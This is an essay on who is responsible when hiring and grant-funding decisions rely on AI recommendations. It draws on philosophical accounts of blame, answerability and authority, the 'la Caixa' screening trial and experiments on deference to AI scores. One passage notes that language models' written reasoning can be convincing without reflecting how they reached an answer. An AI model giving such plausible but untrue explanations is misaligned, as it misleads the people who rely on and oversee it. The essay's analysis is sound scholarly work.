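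Kozlovski imagines that April complains and an investigation finds Herbert "responsible". This could mean that he deserves blame (accountability), that he is the person who can explain and justify the decision (answerability), or that the decision expresses his values (attributability). Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes the same three senses and notes that they can apply to different people, as when a manager takes the blame for a decision her employee made. Herbert is responsible in all three senses when he discriminates by himself, but Kozlovski thinks he is responsible in none of them when he follows the biased system.

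### What Herbert would need to deserve blame

Baum and colleagues rely on a common view that people are to blame only for what they were in a position to know they were doing. If a woman flips a light switch and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour, her one act both turns on a light and kills someone. She is responsible for it only as turning on a light. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

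An explanation of the recommendation could give him that knowledge. If the system used April's race directly, he would see it at once. It more likely used details that correlate with race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might then recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, become suspicious, and check how the system rated similar candidates.

Herbert's position is even worse when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the ten best applications and put April in his top three, but the system left her out of its own. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues say that his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. They conclude that unexplained recommendations are pointless when he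 agrees with them and undermine his responsibility when he doesn't.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Agreement is useful if Herbert and the system reached their results independently, because it makes both results more likely to be right. A good track record can also settle a disagreement, as Baum and colleagues concede. The managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues could sensibly have deferred to their hiring test without knowing how it worked, because the people it favoured stayed longer. But such a track record shows only who is usually right about which recruits will stay, so Herbert could not use it to find out whether he was discriminating against April.

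### What he would need to answer for the decision, and to own it

Herbert can explain why he trusted the system, but he cannot say what was wrong with April's application. Kozlovski says this makes him a messenger for the system's verdict. To answer for the decision, he needs reasons that compare April with Abigail, the candidate who got the job. For example, "limited management experience" does not explain why he rejected April if Abigail has just as little.

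Answerability therefore requires more than accountability does. To know whether he is doing wrong, Herbert mainly needs to know whether a bad reason decided the result. To justify the result, he also needs to know how the system weighed one candidate's strengths against the other's, and whether the reasons favoured either candidate.

Attributability is about whose decision it was. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. If she reads every application herself, her choice reflects these values. If she follows a tool without knowing how it weighs experience against education or how it treats her commitment to diversity, the choice is less hers, even if the tool makes no factual errors and the values it reflects happen to match her own. Herbert has the same problem, as Judge Joe did with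 his sentencing program, so it would be unfair to call Herbert a racist because of April's rejection.

Zeiser considers three remedies. The tool could show the values built into it clearly enough for Susan to endorse them, let her adjust those values, or provide only information and leave the recommendation to her. The last option still involves value judgements, because developers choose what to measure and whose data to use. In one study, commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because the training data were unrepresentative.

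It is less clear how much Susan's own values should matter. She hires on behalf of a company, and applicants might reasonably prefer its published criteria to her feelings about workaholics. Zeiser leaves open which decisions need this kind of ownership. A department choosing a professor probably needs it, since its members will work with the person. For ordinary grants, it may be enough that identifiable people at the funder understood and endorsed the criteria.

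### Whether explanations are the remedy

Baum and colleagues want decision support systems to give reasons as a human adviser would. The system should state which facts counted for and against a candidate, how strongly, and which facts changed the weight of others. In one version of their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system therefore gives her degree no weight, and it also treats the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples in this version, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

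Suppose the system had said only that it would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. Herbert would not know whether the bribe had cancelled an advantage, counted against her, or both, so he would struggle to work out where he and the system disagreed. If the system had instead given its reasons and the strength of each, he could see where they disagreed, and he would be fully to blame if he then hired her for her mother's connections.

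Such reasons are hard to get from a modern model. One common method builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar cases, then explains the simpler one. This can be very useful and can expose faults, such as a classifier's reliance on snow to tell wolves from huskies. However, Kozlovski notes that such an explanation may be plausible but not true of the original model. He raises the same problem with language models that write out their reasoning, citing a finding by Barez and colleagues that the written steps can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

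A false explanation could leave Herbert worse off than having none. With no explanation, he at least knows that he doesn't know why the system rejected April. If the system gives a respectable reason, such as gaps in her experience, he may stop looking and, in good faith, give her a justification that had nothing to do with her rejection.

Baum and colleagues reply that human explanations are also simplified, and that people usually mention only their most important reasons. This is true, but not very reassuring in a case of discrimination. A model may use thousands of details, each with a tiny effect, and a short list of the most influential could omit the many weaker ones that together stand in for race.

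Kozlovski quotes a more sceptical view from Santoni de Sio's *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024), that explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps. It isn't sufficient because Herbert might receive a perfect explanation but have only 30 seconds to read it, or have a boss who discourages him from rejecting recommendations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that enthusiasts for explainable AI tend to overlook these psychological and social conditions.

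It is harder to say whether explanations are necessary, because the answer differs for blame and answerability. Herbert's company could discover the bias without any explanation by running invented applications through the system and changing one detail that suggests race at a time. Baum and colleagues caution that developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that overall statistics can hide bias. Invented applications avoid some of this difficulty, though testers still have to think of the right groups to check. If the test exposed the bias and Herbert kept using the system, he would be to blame even if no one could explain the model.

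Such a test would not tell April why she lost. But Herbert could read her application properly, compare it with Abigail's and reach his own decision. He could then answer for that decision with his own reasons, even though the system's were obscure. This would take the time that the software was supposed to save, so it is realistic for a few finalists but much less so for 400 proposals.

### Responsibility for choosing to rely on the system

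Many people will feel that Herbert has got off too lightly so far, since nobody forced him to follow the recommendation. On this view, he is responsible for relying on a system he did not understand, much as someone who decides by tossing a coin is responsible for using a coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer some support for this with the example of pilots, who are supposed to check before a flight, or have others check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame if he later cannot avoid a collision. If he checked properly, he may not be to blame, because he has to trust engineers and inspectors, and the fault may lie with them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

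Herbert did rely on an inspection, since the system was accredited. His excuse is fairly good in the original example because Baum and colleagues stipulate that he had good reason to trust the system. Real managers would have a weaker excuse, because it is widely known that hiring software can be biased. A careful manager would ask what the accreditors tested and whether their tests included applicants like April. Zeiser accepts that someone who cannot explain a decision may still deserve blame for negligence. But Herbert would then be guilty of carelessness, which is a different wrong from rejecting someone because of her race.

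The other obvious candidates are the people who designed the system, bought it or told Herbert to use it. Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming them will usually work. With so many people involved, each can point to someone else, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular error. The system might even be the least biased one possible, in which case its makers did nothing wrong. They therefore want a person to make each decision, someone who can be directly responsible for it. That person has an incentive to be careful, and April can demand an apology from them. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. April's case seems different because people built and used the system that harmed her.

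Their argument about foresight is weaker than it looks. The company could predict that a hiring system might treat some group unfairly, even if nobody could predict that it would reject April. If the company never checked who was being rejected, it can hardly claim to be surprised. Blaming the managers for this would not excuse Herbert, because several people can be fully to blame for different failures that led to the same result.

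Some philosophers think a few gaps in responsibility are acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are unavoidable, but they object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI.

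### The moral crumple zone

In practice, organisations usually blame someone for a harm, and they may blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term that Susienka borrowed through Karen Yeung. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming whoever was nearest to the failure protects the technology's reputation.

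Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

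Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. The designers and managers also had control over what happened, though they were further from the pumps.

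Elish's argument makes the proposal from Baum and colleagues look riskier. They recommend a human in the loop partly because that person is an easily identified candidate for blame, but this also makes the person a good crumple zone. Both works discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Baum and colleagues call the person at the wheel the most salient candidate for responsibility, although not the only one. Elish is suspicious of that salience because it can hide other people who had as much control or more.

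The two positions are compatible if an institution adopts all of Baum and colleagues' proposal, under which Herbert is directly responsible only if he could find out why the system made its recommendation. An employer that keeps Herbert in the loop but leaves out the explanation can blame him for a decision without having given him the means to make a better one.

### What the funder can tell applicant 21

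Suppose the funder's software ranks a proposal 21st, one place below the cutoff, and the applicant asks why nobody read it. The panel is in a weaker position than Herbert, who at least knew about April's application and decided to reject her. The panel made no decision about this applicant and may not know her name. Its members cannot explain her rank, and her rejection does not express their values.

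A programme officer can tell a rejected applicant her proposal's rank and the cutoff, but perhaps nothing more. The supplier's engineers may know how they trained the model, but they did not set the cutoff at 20 proposals, and their employer may want to keep the details secret. The director who bought the software and set the cutoff can explain both choices, but may not know why this proposal ranked 21st and another ranked 20th.

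If the funder is a public body, this is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a public accountability gap. Officials who once dealt with people directly lose discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whose work the public rarely sees. An analyst who adjusted the model may have had more influence on applicant 21's result than anyone on the panel.

The explanation the funder could give her also depends on the software. With a fixed rule, the funder could list her points and show where her proposal scored lower than the one in 20th place. With a model trained on past scores, it could say only that her proposal resembled less successful ones, unless it had a reliable way to explain the model. A language model would write a fluent page of weaknesses, but the funder would need some evidence that those weaknesses had led to the rating before giving them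 to her as the reason.

The chief executive could promise to take the blame for anything the software does, which Zeiser calls "blank check responsibility". Applicant 21 would then have someone to complain about, but still no answer. The panel's chair would be a worse choice, because if the chair signs a letter saying that the panel could not support her proposal, the applicant will naturally blame the panel, which never saw the proposal.

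To satisfy tracing, the funder should appoint someone before the call opens who understands how the ranking works and where it tends to fail, and who accepts that applicants may hold them responsible for its failures. The director, with technical help, is probably the best candidate. This person would need the power to move the cutoff, send a doubtful case to the panel or stop using the software, because otherwise the funder would only have created another crumple zone. They could then tell applicant 21 that software ranked her proposal 21st, that nobody read it, and that the funder stopped at 20 because the panel had time to discuss only that many. They would also have to explain her rank or admit that they could not.

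## How screening, ranking and framing settle a choice before people make it

The funder's panel can turn down any proposal it reads, but it did not decide to leave applicant 21's unread. Her rejection is a case of pre-emption, in which a choice is wholly or partly settled before the person with final authority weighs it. This can happen in two ways. Software or another person may remove options in advance or arrange them in a way that influences how the panel sees them. Or the panel may have all the options in front of it but let a recommendation replace its own weighing of them. If the 20 finalists reached the panel in random order and without scores, the software would have limited the panel's options without influencing how it weighed them.

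### Removing and arranging the options

The bluntest method is to remove options before a person sees them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a hiring manager at a technology company who uses a CV filter to cut 250 applicants for a junior post to five or six. She can interview those few carefully, but that doesn't help the other 240 or so. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) makes a similar point about social network moderators. Software flags suspicious posts and deletes some of them at once, so the moderators see only the flagged posts that remain.

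An organisation can exclude an outcome as well as a candidate. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk-assessment tool that could recommend releasing a detainee, until the agency removed that option. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, cites an estimate that this halved releases, although the agency changed only the tool's settings and made no formal rule. A journal would do something similar if its editorial software offered only "reject" and "major revision" after a low score.

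Ranking proposals can affect which ones get funded, even if none are removed. Suppose the panel has 10 grants to award, works down its list of 20 proposals from the top, and funds 7 of the first 10. The other 10 then compete for the remaining 3 grants, probably late in the day. An alphabetical list would put the later proposals at the same disadvantage, but a ranking also gives the panel a reason to expect them to be worse.

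A displayed score can mislead through its label alone. The charts that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues built at "la Caixa" show a "quality score", which is 1 minus the model's estimated probability that a proposal belongs to the bottom class. A dull but competent proposal might get 0.95 and a brilliant, unusual one 0.6. The number measures how safely a proposal resembles earlier ones that avoided low marks, which is not what most readers would understand by quality. (How far such numbers actually move evaluators is a question for experiments.)

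Summaries can settle a choice by leaving something out. Suppose a reviewer calls a project excellent provided that a new imaging centre opens on time, and the summary for the panel keeps "excellent" but drops the condition. Hill points out that careful evaluation later cannot restore a qualification that has already disappeared. The panel can't ask about the condition because its members don't know it existed.

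A default is what happens if nobody acts. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of employers who enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, which tends to raise membership without removing any option. A funder's software could similarly tick the top 10 proposals and let the panel untick them. Panel members would have to propose any change and probably defend it, but they could accept the software's selection without giving reasons.

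The wording of a yes-or-no question can also affect the answer. Koralus cites experiments in which people chose differently depending on whether they had to accept an option or reject one, even though the choice was the same. An editor who asks "Is there a good reason to keep this manuscript?" will look for merits, and one who asks "Is there a good reason to reject it?" will look for faults. A manuscript with no great merits and no serious faults would therefore be rejected under the first question but kept under the second.

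These psychological effects are less reliable than popular books suggest. Koralus notes that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large, and that experience weakens some of them. He also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence for "nudges" (small changes to how people meet a choice) after correcting for publication bias. Experienced panel members may therefore be fairly good at resisting a pre-ticked box. But their experience doesn't protect them against exclusion, because exclusion doesn't depend on influencing how they think.

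Finally, people can end up considering only the criteria built into a system. Disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and required fields and produces the official explanation of their decision. The regulations set the legal standard, but Talbert argues that the program affects which lines of reasoning examiners can practically use. A court that later reviews the case sees only the program's explanation, so it cannot tell that a line of reasoning is missing.

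Hill raises the same possibility for work that arrives already scored, ranked or screened, where people may discuss little besides the machine's criteria. For example, a funder's form might have boxes for quality, method, impact and team, but none for a panel member's suspicion that another charity has already paid for the project. Unless she raises it aloud, her suspicion will not affect the total score.

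### When the panel can only accept or refuse

The power to reject any recommendation can give little protection when somebody else controls the proposal, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed when they studied votes on school budgets in the 1970s. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 50, she prefers budgets closer to 50, and the budget will be 20 if the proposal fails. That fallback is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept any budget up to 30 above her ideal. A school board that wants as much money as possible can propose 80 and win, assuming she votes yes when she is indifferent.

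The board has power because the fallback is bad for the voter. If the fallback budget is 40, the board can get up to 60, but if it is 50, the board can get only the 50 that the voter wants.

The funder's panel could face the same problem. Suppose it wants 5 of the 10 grants to go to clinical research. If it rejects the list, it will miss a deadline and the funder will repeat last year's split, which had 2 clinical grants. Whoever draws up a fixed list of 10 could then include as many as 8 clinical projects without the panel preferring to reject it. The funder's panel actually has more freedom than that, because it picks 10 proposals from 20. But if 16 of those 20 are clinical, it has to fund at least 6 clinical projects, one more than it wants, or leave money unspent.

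Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, shortlisting software has no aims of its own, though the people who configure it might. A shortlist can also lean heavily in one direction without anyone intending it. Suppliers may gain influence over many institutions at once. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The chief executive of the company behind it could affect bail decisions across many US jurisdictions by telling engineers which understanding of fairness to use. Previously, nobody could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

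### How much of the choice the panel makes

A rough way to measure the panel's share of the choice is to count possible outcomes. There are about 26 billion billion ways to pick 10 proposals from 400, but only 184,756 ways to pick 10 from 20. Such different numbers are easier to compare in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the possibilities:

- 10 from 400: log₂ C(400, 10) ≈ 64.5 bits
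- 10 from 20: log₂ C(20, 10) ≈ 17.5 bits

On this count the panel makes about 27% of the choice, and the shortlist has made the rest before the panel meets.

The count is crude because it treats every set of 10 as an equally serious possibility. If 300 of the 400 proposals are so weak that anyone would reject them, the real choice is 10 from 100, which takes about 44 bits, and the panel's share rises to 40%. Bits also don't measure importance, so a choice between two almost identical projects counts as much as one between a cure and a fraud. A panel that funds the top 10 on its list is credited with 17.5 bits even though it added nothing.

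A more useful measure may be how often the shortlist omits a proposal the panel would have picked. Suppose the panel would have picked a particular ten if it had read all 400 proposals, and each of the ten has a 95% chance of reaching the shortlist, independently of the others. All ten would get through about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The panel would lose exactly one of them 31.5% of the time and two or more 8.6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of keeping all ten, the funder would need software that kept each one with a probability of about 99.5%.

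This calculation assumes that screening errors are independent, which is unlikely, because a model that mishandles one unusual combination of disciplines will probably mishandle the next. The panel might therefore keep all ten of its favourites if they are conventional, or lose all ten if they are unusual. The calculation also assumes that the panel has ten clear favourites, but the proposal that replaces a lost favourite may be just as good. In that case the loss to research is small, although the applicant still loses a grant. The panel's favourites are also not necessarily the best proposals.

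The same arithmetic applies to human screeners. A programme officer who shortlisted 20 proposals by hand would leave the panel with the same 17.5 bits, and would lose favourites just as often if her success rate were also 95%. To measure the real rate for either kind of screener, somebody has to assess the proposals that screening would have removed.

### The "la Caixa" trial

The "la Caixa" Foundation did this in 2022. It ran its three models alongside the ordinary competition without letting them affect any result. Since all 546 eligible proposals went to peer review as usual, the foundation could later check how the flagged ones had done. (Carbonell Cortés and colleagues work for the foundation and its technology suppliers, so this is not an independent evaluation, though they report its failures openly.)

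Eligibility reviewers oversaw the models. They had served on the foundation's earlier selection committees and knew what kinds of project usually won. In the trial they received the 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged and 13 that none had, and they knew the batch contained both. They read more superficially than ordinary peer reviewers because they only had to say whether they had a reasonable doubt about discarding a proposal. They had full discretion to ignore the models.

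The reviewers restored 30 of the 116 proposals that all three models flagged, which would have left 86 removed and 460 for peer review. None of the 30 reached the interview stage in the real competition, but two proposals that both reviewers had agreed to discard won grants.

The system had flagged one of these two winners. The other was among the 13 that no model had flagged, so the reviewers made that mistake by themselves, although they may have been suspicious of everything in the batch. In normal use they would never have seen the unflagged winner.

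Both winning proposals described projects unlike those that usually succeed. Peer reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged one, because some thought its impact would be too local. The models were trained on past reviewers' scores, and the eligibility reviewers had sat on past committees, so it isn't surprising that they shared a blind spot. A human check gives limited protection when the people doing it judge proposals by the same standards the model learned.

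If the foundation funded about 5% of applications that year, it made around 27 grants, and screening would have removed one of them. The trial therefore suggests a survival rate of about 96%, close to the 95% assumed for the imaginary funder, but one lost grant is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

Of the 35 proposals that the reviewers restored in the live call of 2023, one reached the interviews, but it did not win a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say these cases show how important the human reviewers are. The figures support this only weakly, since over the two years the reviewers rescued no eventual winners and confirmed the removal of the one winner the system had flagged. Still, they did more than approve the system's list, restoring 26% of the unanimously flagged proposals in the trial and 36% in the live call.

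Nobody knows whether any of the 63 proposals removed in 2023 would have won, because they never went to peer review. The foundation lost its best way of discovering wrongful removals when it put the system into use. It also plans to retrain the models every year and to count removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though they have no scores. A good proposal removed by mistake would then make the models more likely to flag similar ones.

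The eligibility reviewers also said that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal might prejudice them, and they discussed whether the foundation should withhold this information. The foundation replied that reviewers would then have to review every proposal fully, which would defeat the purpose of using the algorithm. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that overseers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm, since they then don't have to justify a different view. But they stress that wrongly removing a good proposal may lose a valuable project, whereas wrongly restoring a weak one takes some reviewing time.

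### When a recommendation replaces the evaluator's reasons

If a reviewer at "la Caixa" confirmed a removal because of the flag rather than what she had read, the flag had replaced her own judgement. Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when such a replacement is proper. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, expecting the arbitrator to weigh their arguments and give a ruling. Arbitration would be pointless if they then added the ruling to their arguments and weighed everything again.

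Raz generalised this into the pre-emption thesis. In a passage quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he says that an authority's instruction "should exclude and take the place of some" of the other reasons rather than being added to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) divides a pre-emptive reason into a reason to do as the authority says, whatever the content of the instruction, and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it.

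The exclusion usually has limits. A manager's instruction can override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but it may not override an objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Suppose the funder's director rules that nobody may hold more than two grants. The panel should not debate whether grants should be spread around each time a leading researcher applies, but it would still have to object if the rule turned out to be illegal.

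Software seems to lack the standing to give authoritative instructions. According to Leiter Reports' *On Raz’s Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone’s View* (2010), Raz thinks such an instruction must express somebody's view about what people ought to do, and that people must be able to understand it without going back to the reasons behind it. A panel can easily read a score of 7.2 without reconsidering the proposal's merits, but it is much less clear whose view the score expresses.

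The director decided to use the software, but neither the director nor anyone else formed the view that applicant 21 belongs below 20 others. The blog makes a similar distinction about law. Some legal systems have a rule, accepted by officials, that makes certain moral standards legally binding. Lisa Christensen Gee, a law student, pointed out that this rule expresses the officials' own view. That is true, according to the blog, but a particular standard brought in by the rule may still express nobody's view. A fixed scoring rule comes closer to an authoritative instruction than the model's ranking does, because somebody at least decided what would earn points.

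Still, people can obey something that has no right to be obeyed. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) compares an AI system with a small girl who gives orders to her older siblings. They have no obligation to obey her, but they may choose to play along. Philosophers say a state has "de facto" authority when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. If panel members believe that the score already reflects everything, it can displace their own reasons in practice, whether or not it has legitimate authority.

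They might even be right to let it. As McMyler explains, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's idea from action to belief, so that an expert's judgement can replace a person's own reasons for believing something. Lange (2025) considers the same view of AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and calls it AI preemptionism. The argument for it is based on track records. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a reviewer about 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the tool will be right on about 27 of those. Unless the reviewer can tell which 7 or so the tool got wrong, she does best to follow it every time.

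In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that this is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A colleague's excellent judgement may give the panel good reason to take her advice, but it does not entitle her to give the panel orders. His objection leaves open whether the panel would be wise to defer to the tool, which depends mostly on what the tool can take into account.

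Lange argues against letting a system's output fully replace the user's own reasons. A tool may lack information that the user has, and users who have seen it succeed may wrongly assume that it takes everything into account. It also gives no sign of uncertainty on questions it cannot handle well. If it gives no reasons, a user who abandons her own is left with none. He therefore thinks users should treat a reliable system's output as one weighty reason among others. They should still defer to it by default, except when the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not take into account.

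Adding a score to one's own reasons would suit the panel member who knows of another laboratory's failed experiment. But if she thinks a proposal's statistics are weak, and the software gave it a low score for the same weakness, she will count the fault twice, which she wouldn't do if the score replaced her reasons. To combine the score with her own reasons properly, she would have to know what went into it, and she usually can't find out when the model was trained on past decisions.

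The track-record argument also applies only where a tool can build a track record. A tool can build one for finding faulty randomisation but not for judging which of two sound proposals matters more, so the panel has no good reason to defer to it on that question.

### Values that change without anyone noticing

A recommendation's influence may outlast a single decision. Buijsman and colleagues argue that advice from an AI system can gradually change what an expert cares about. They start from the idea that people govern themselves only if their values are authentically their own. A hiring manager who believes in fairness might use a biased CV filter and so act against a value she still holds. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about cases where the value itself changes.

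Values change all the time, often for good reasons, so one proposal sets a minimum condition for an authentic change: the person must in principle be able to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether the new value fits her deeper commitments. On this account, a lost skill may return when the system is taken away, while a changed value is harder to detect and repair.

Vicente and Matute asked people to classify medical images and gave some of them help from a biased AI. Those who had the help made more errors in line with the AI's bias, and continued to do so in a later round without it. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. The participants tended to write what the assistant favoured and to express similar opinions afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when the assistant agreed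 with them, and only 30% when it disagreed.

This shows that a biased system can influence people who do not notice, but the rest of the argument is an extrapolation. The image experiment concerned classification errors rather than values, and it tested people on only one task after the help ended. Neither result shows that an expert's standards drift over years of use, which Buijsman and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

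It is a plausible hypothesis for the funder. A panel member might care most about original ideas, while the software favours proposals with plenty of pilot data. Every year she reads 20 finalists, nearly all with impressive pilot data, and never sees the riskier proposals. After a few rounds she may come to think of pilot data as a mark of a serious proposal, without considering any argument for this. If the funder then trains the next version of the model on her scores, those scores will appear to confirm that the model's selections were right.

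Human colleagues also shape each other's standards without noticing, and a new panel member usually learns what counts as good from the others. But she can ask them why they value something, and she may hear them disagree, neither of which is possible with a shortlist.

### Arranging options to save attention

Somebody has to arrange the options because a panel's attention is limited. With 100 hours for 400 proposals, a panel can spend 15 minutes on each or five hours on each of 20. Koralus argues that too many complex decisions can make people ineffective, which itself threatens their ability to act. Hill adds that prior evaluation can direct scarce attention to anomalies and make results more consistent.

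The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading supporter of nudges, argues that arranging choices is unavoidable because every choice is made in some setting that may influence it, so it makes no sense to object to arrangement in general. Koralus replies that this stretches the idea of arrangement too far. Many old cities grew up without a plan, and calling their layout "urban planning" would hide how they differ from planned cities. Similarly, proposals piled up as they arrive have an order, but nobody chose it to favour certain applicants. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help the panel work through the proposals.

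How well an arrangement uses people's attention depends on which decisions they check. "La Caixa" had its eligibility reviewers check the proposals it was about to remove, where a mistake would harm an applicant most. The saving was small. Peer reviewers had 13% fewer proposals to read in 2023, and many of the eligibility reviewers doubted that this was worth the trouble. The imaginary funder cuts its panel's reading by 95% by leaving its largest source of possible error unchecked.

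People also eliminated far more proposals before the interview stage at "la Caixa" than the software did. The models and eligibility reviewers together removed 63 proposals in 2023, while ordinary peer reviewers cut the remaining 430 to about 80. The applicants they rejected had at least received a full expert review. About 200 people shared the reviewing, so one reviewer's unusual preferences could affect only a few proposals. The foundation has been trying to widen and rotate that group to limit each person's influence further. By contrast, the imaginary funder applies one model's criteria to all 400 applicants, and will do so again next year unless somebody changes the model.

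## How far evaluators follow the scores they are shown

If the funder's panel sees a score beside each of its 20 proposals, it might follow the scores, ignore them, or use them only to break ties. Two recent experiments had nearly opposite results. People screening job applicants copied a racially biased AI almost exactly, while admissions officers at a selective university made much the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw.

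### Choosing between equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people in the United States online to screen résumés. The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and the résumés of five men, and had four minutes to pick three to interview. Two applicants were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Participants could tell this from the applicants' names and the societies they had joined. Other people had rated the work histories beforehand so that these four applicants would be about equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and picking him showed that a participant wasn't paying attention.

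Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick either one or two White applicants out of three. The main measure was how often participants chose a White majority.

Each participant worked through four scenarios. The first had no advice, and in the other three an AI supposedly recommended some of the applicants. Wilson and colleagues made up this advice so that they could control its bias. Neutral advice recommended one White applicant and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White applicants about as often as three real language models did when they ranked the same kind of résumé, or favoured the other group to the same extent. The results for well-paid jobs were:

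| Advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

The results for low-paid jobs were similar but less clear. Participants chose a White majority 41% of the time without advice and 54% of the time with neutral advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With the two kinds of severely biased advice, they did so 85% and 14% of the time.

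Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who called its recommendations poor still shifted their choices strongly towards non-White applicants for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured those applicants. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant hardly changed their choices when the severe bias matched common stereotypes, but changed them by 49% on average when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice a familiar bias more easily.

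Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status, to detect associations they may not know they have. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but the evidence is thin. The effect of task order differed overall between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also combines scenarios with and without advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

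Participants in the experiment had little reason to resist the AI's advice. The four qualified men were about equally good and one of them had to be left out, so following the AI did not make the choice worse. This is close to Kozlovski's reasons underdetermination, and participants may have used the AI much as they would have used a coin. But the AI's advice was biased, so choices that were each defensible together favoured one race, and a participant who saw only two biased scenarios had little chance of noticing. Some participants were also not reading carefully, since they picked the unqualified applicant in 15% of the original trials, which the analysis leaves out.

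### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real admissions competition at a highly selective US university. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, while applications rose, and it wanted another signal to help its officers decide where to focus their attention. The researchers trained models on past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission, and officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10. The score never admitted or eliminated anyone automatically.

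For the 2022 admissions round, Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way, one from a single earlier year of applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. This design avoids an ethical problem because no applicant received a score that the researchers knew to be worse.

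The quantity they wanted to measure is algorithmic sensitivity, meaning how far a decision depends on which score the decision-maker happens to see. Let *Yᵢ*(*a*) be the decision on applicant *i* if the officer sees score *a*, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. For a higher score *a*ᴴ and a lower score *a*ᴸ:

AS(*a*ᴴ, *a*ᴸ) = E[*Yᵢ*(*a*ᴴ) − *Yᵢ*(*a*ᴸ)]

E stands for the average over applicants. If officers would admit 40% of a group after seeing the higher scores and 30% of the same group after seeing the lower ones, the sensitivity is 0.10. Nobody can observe both decisions for one applicant, but the random draw makes applicants whose higher score was shown comparable to those whose lower score was shown. The measure suits admissions and grants well because it doesn't require anyone to know which decision was right.

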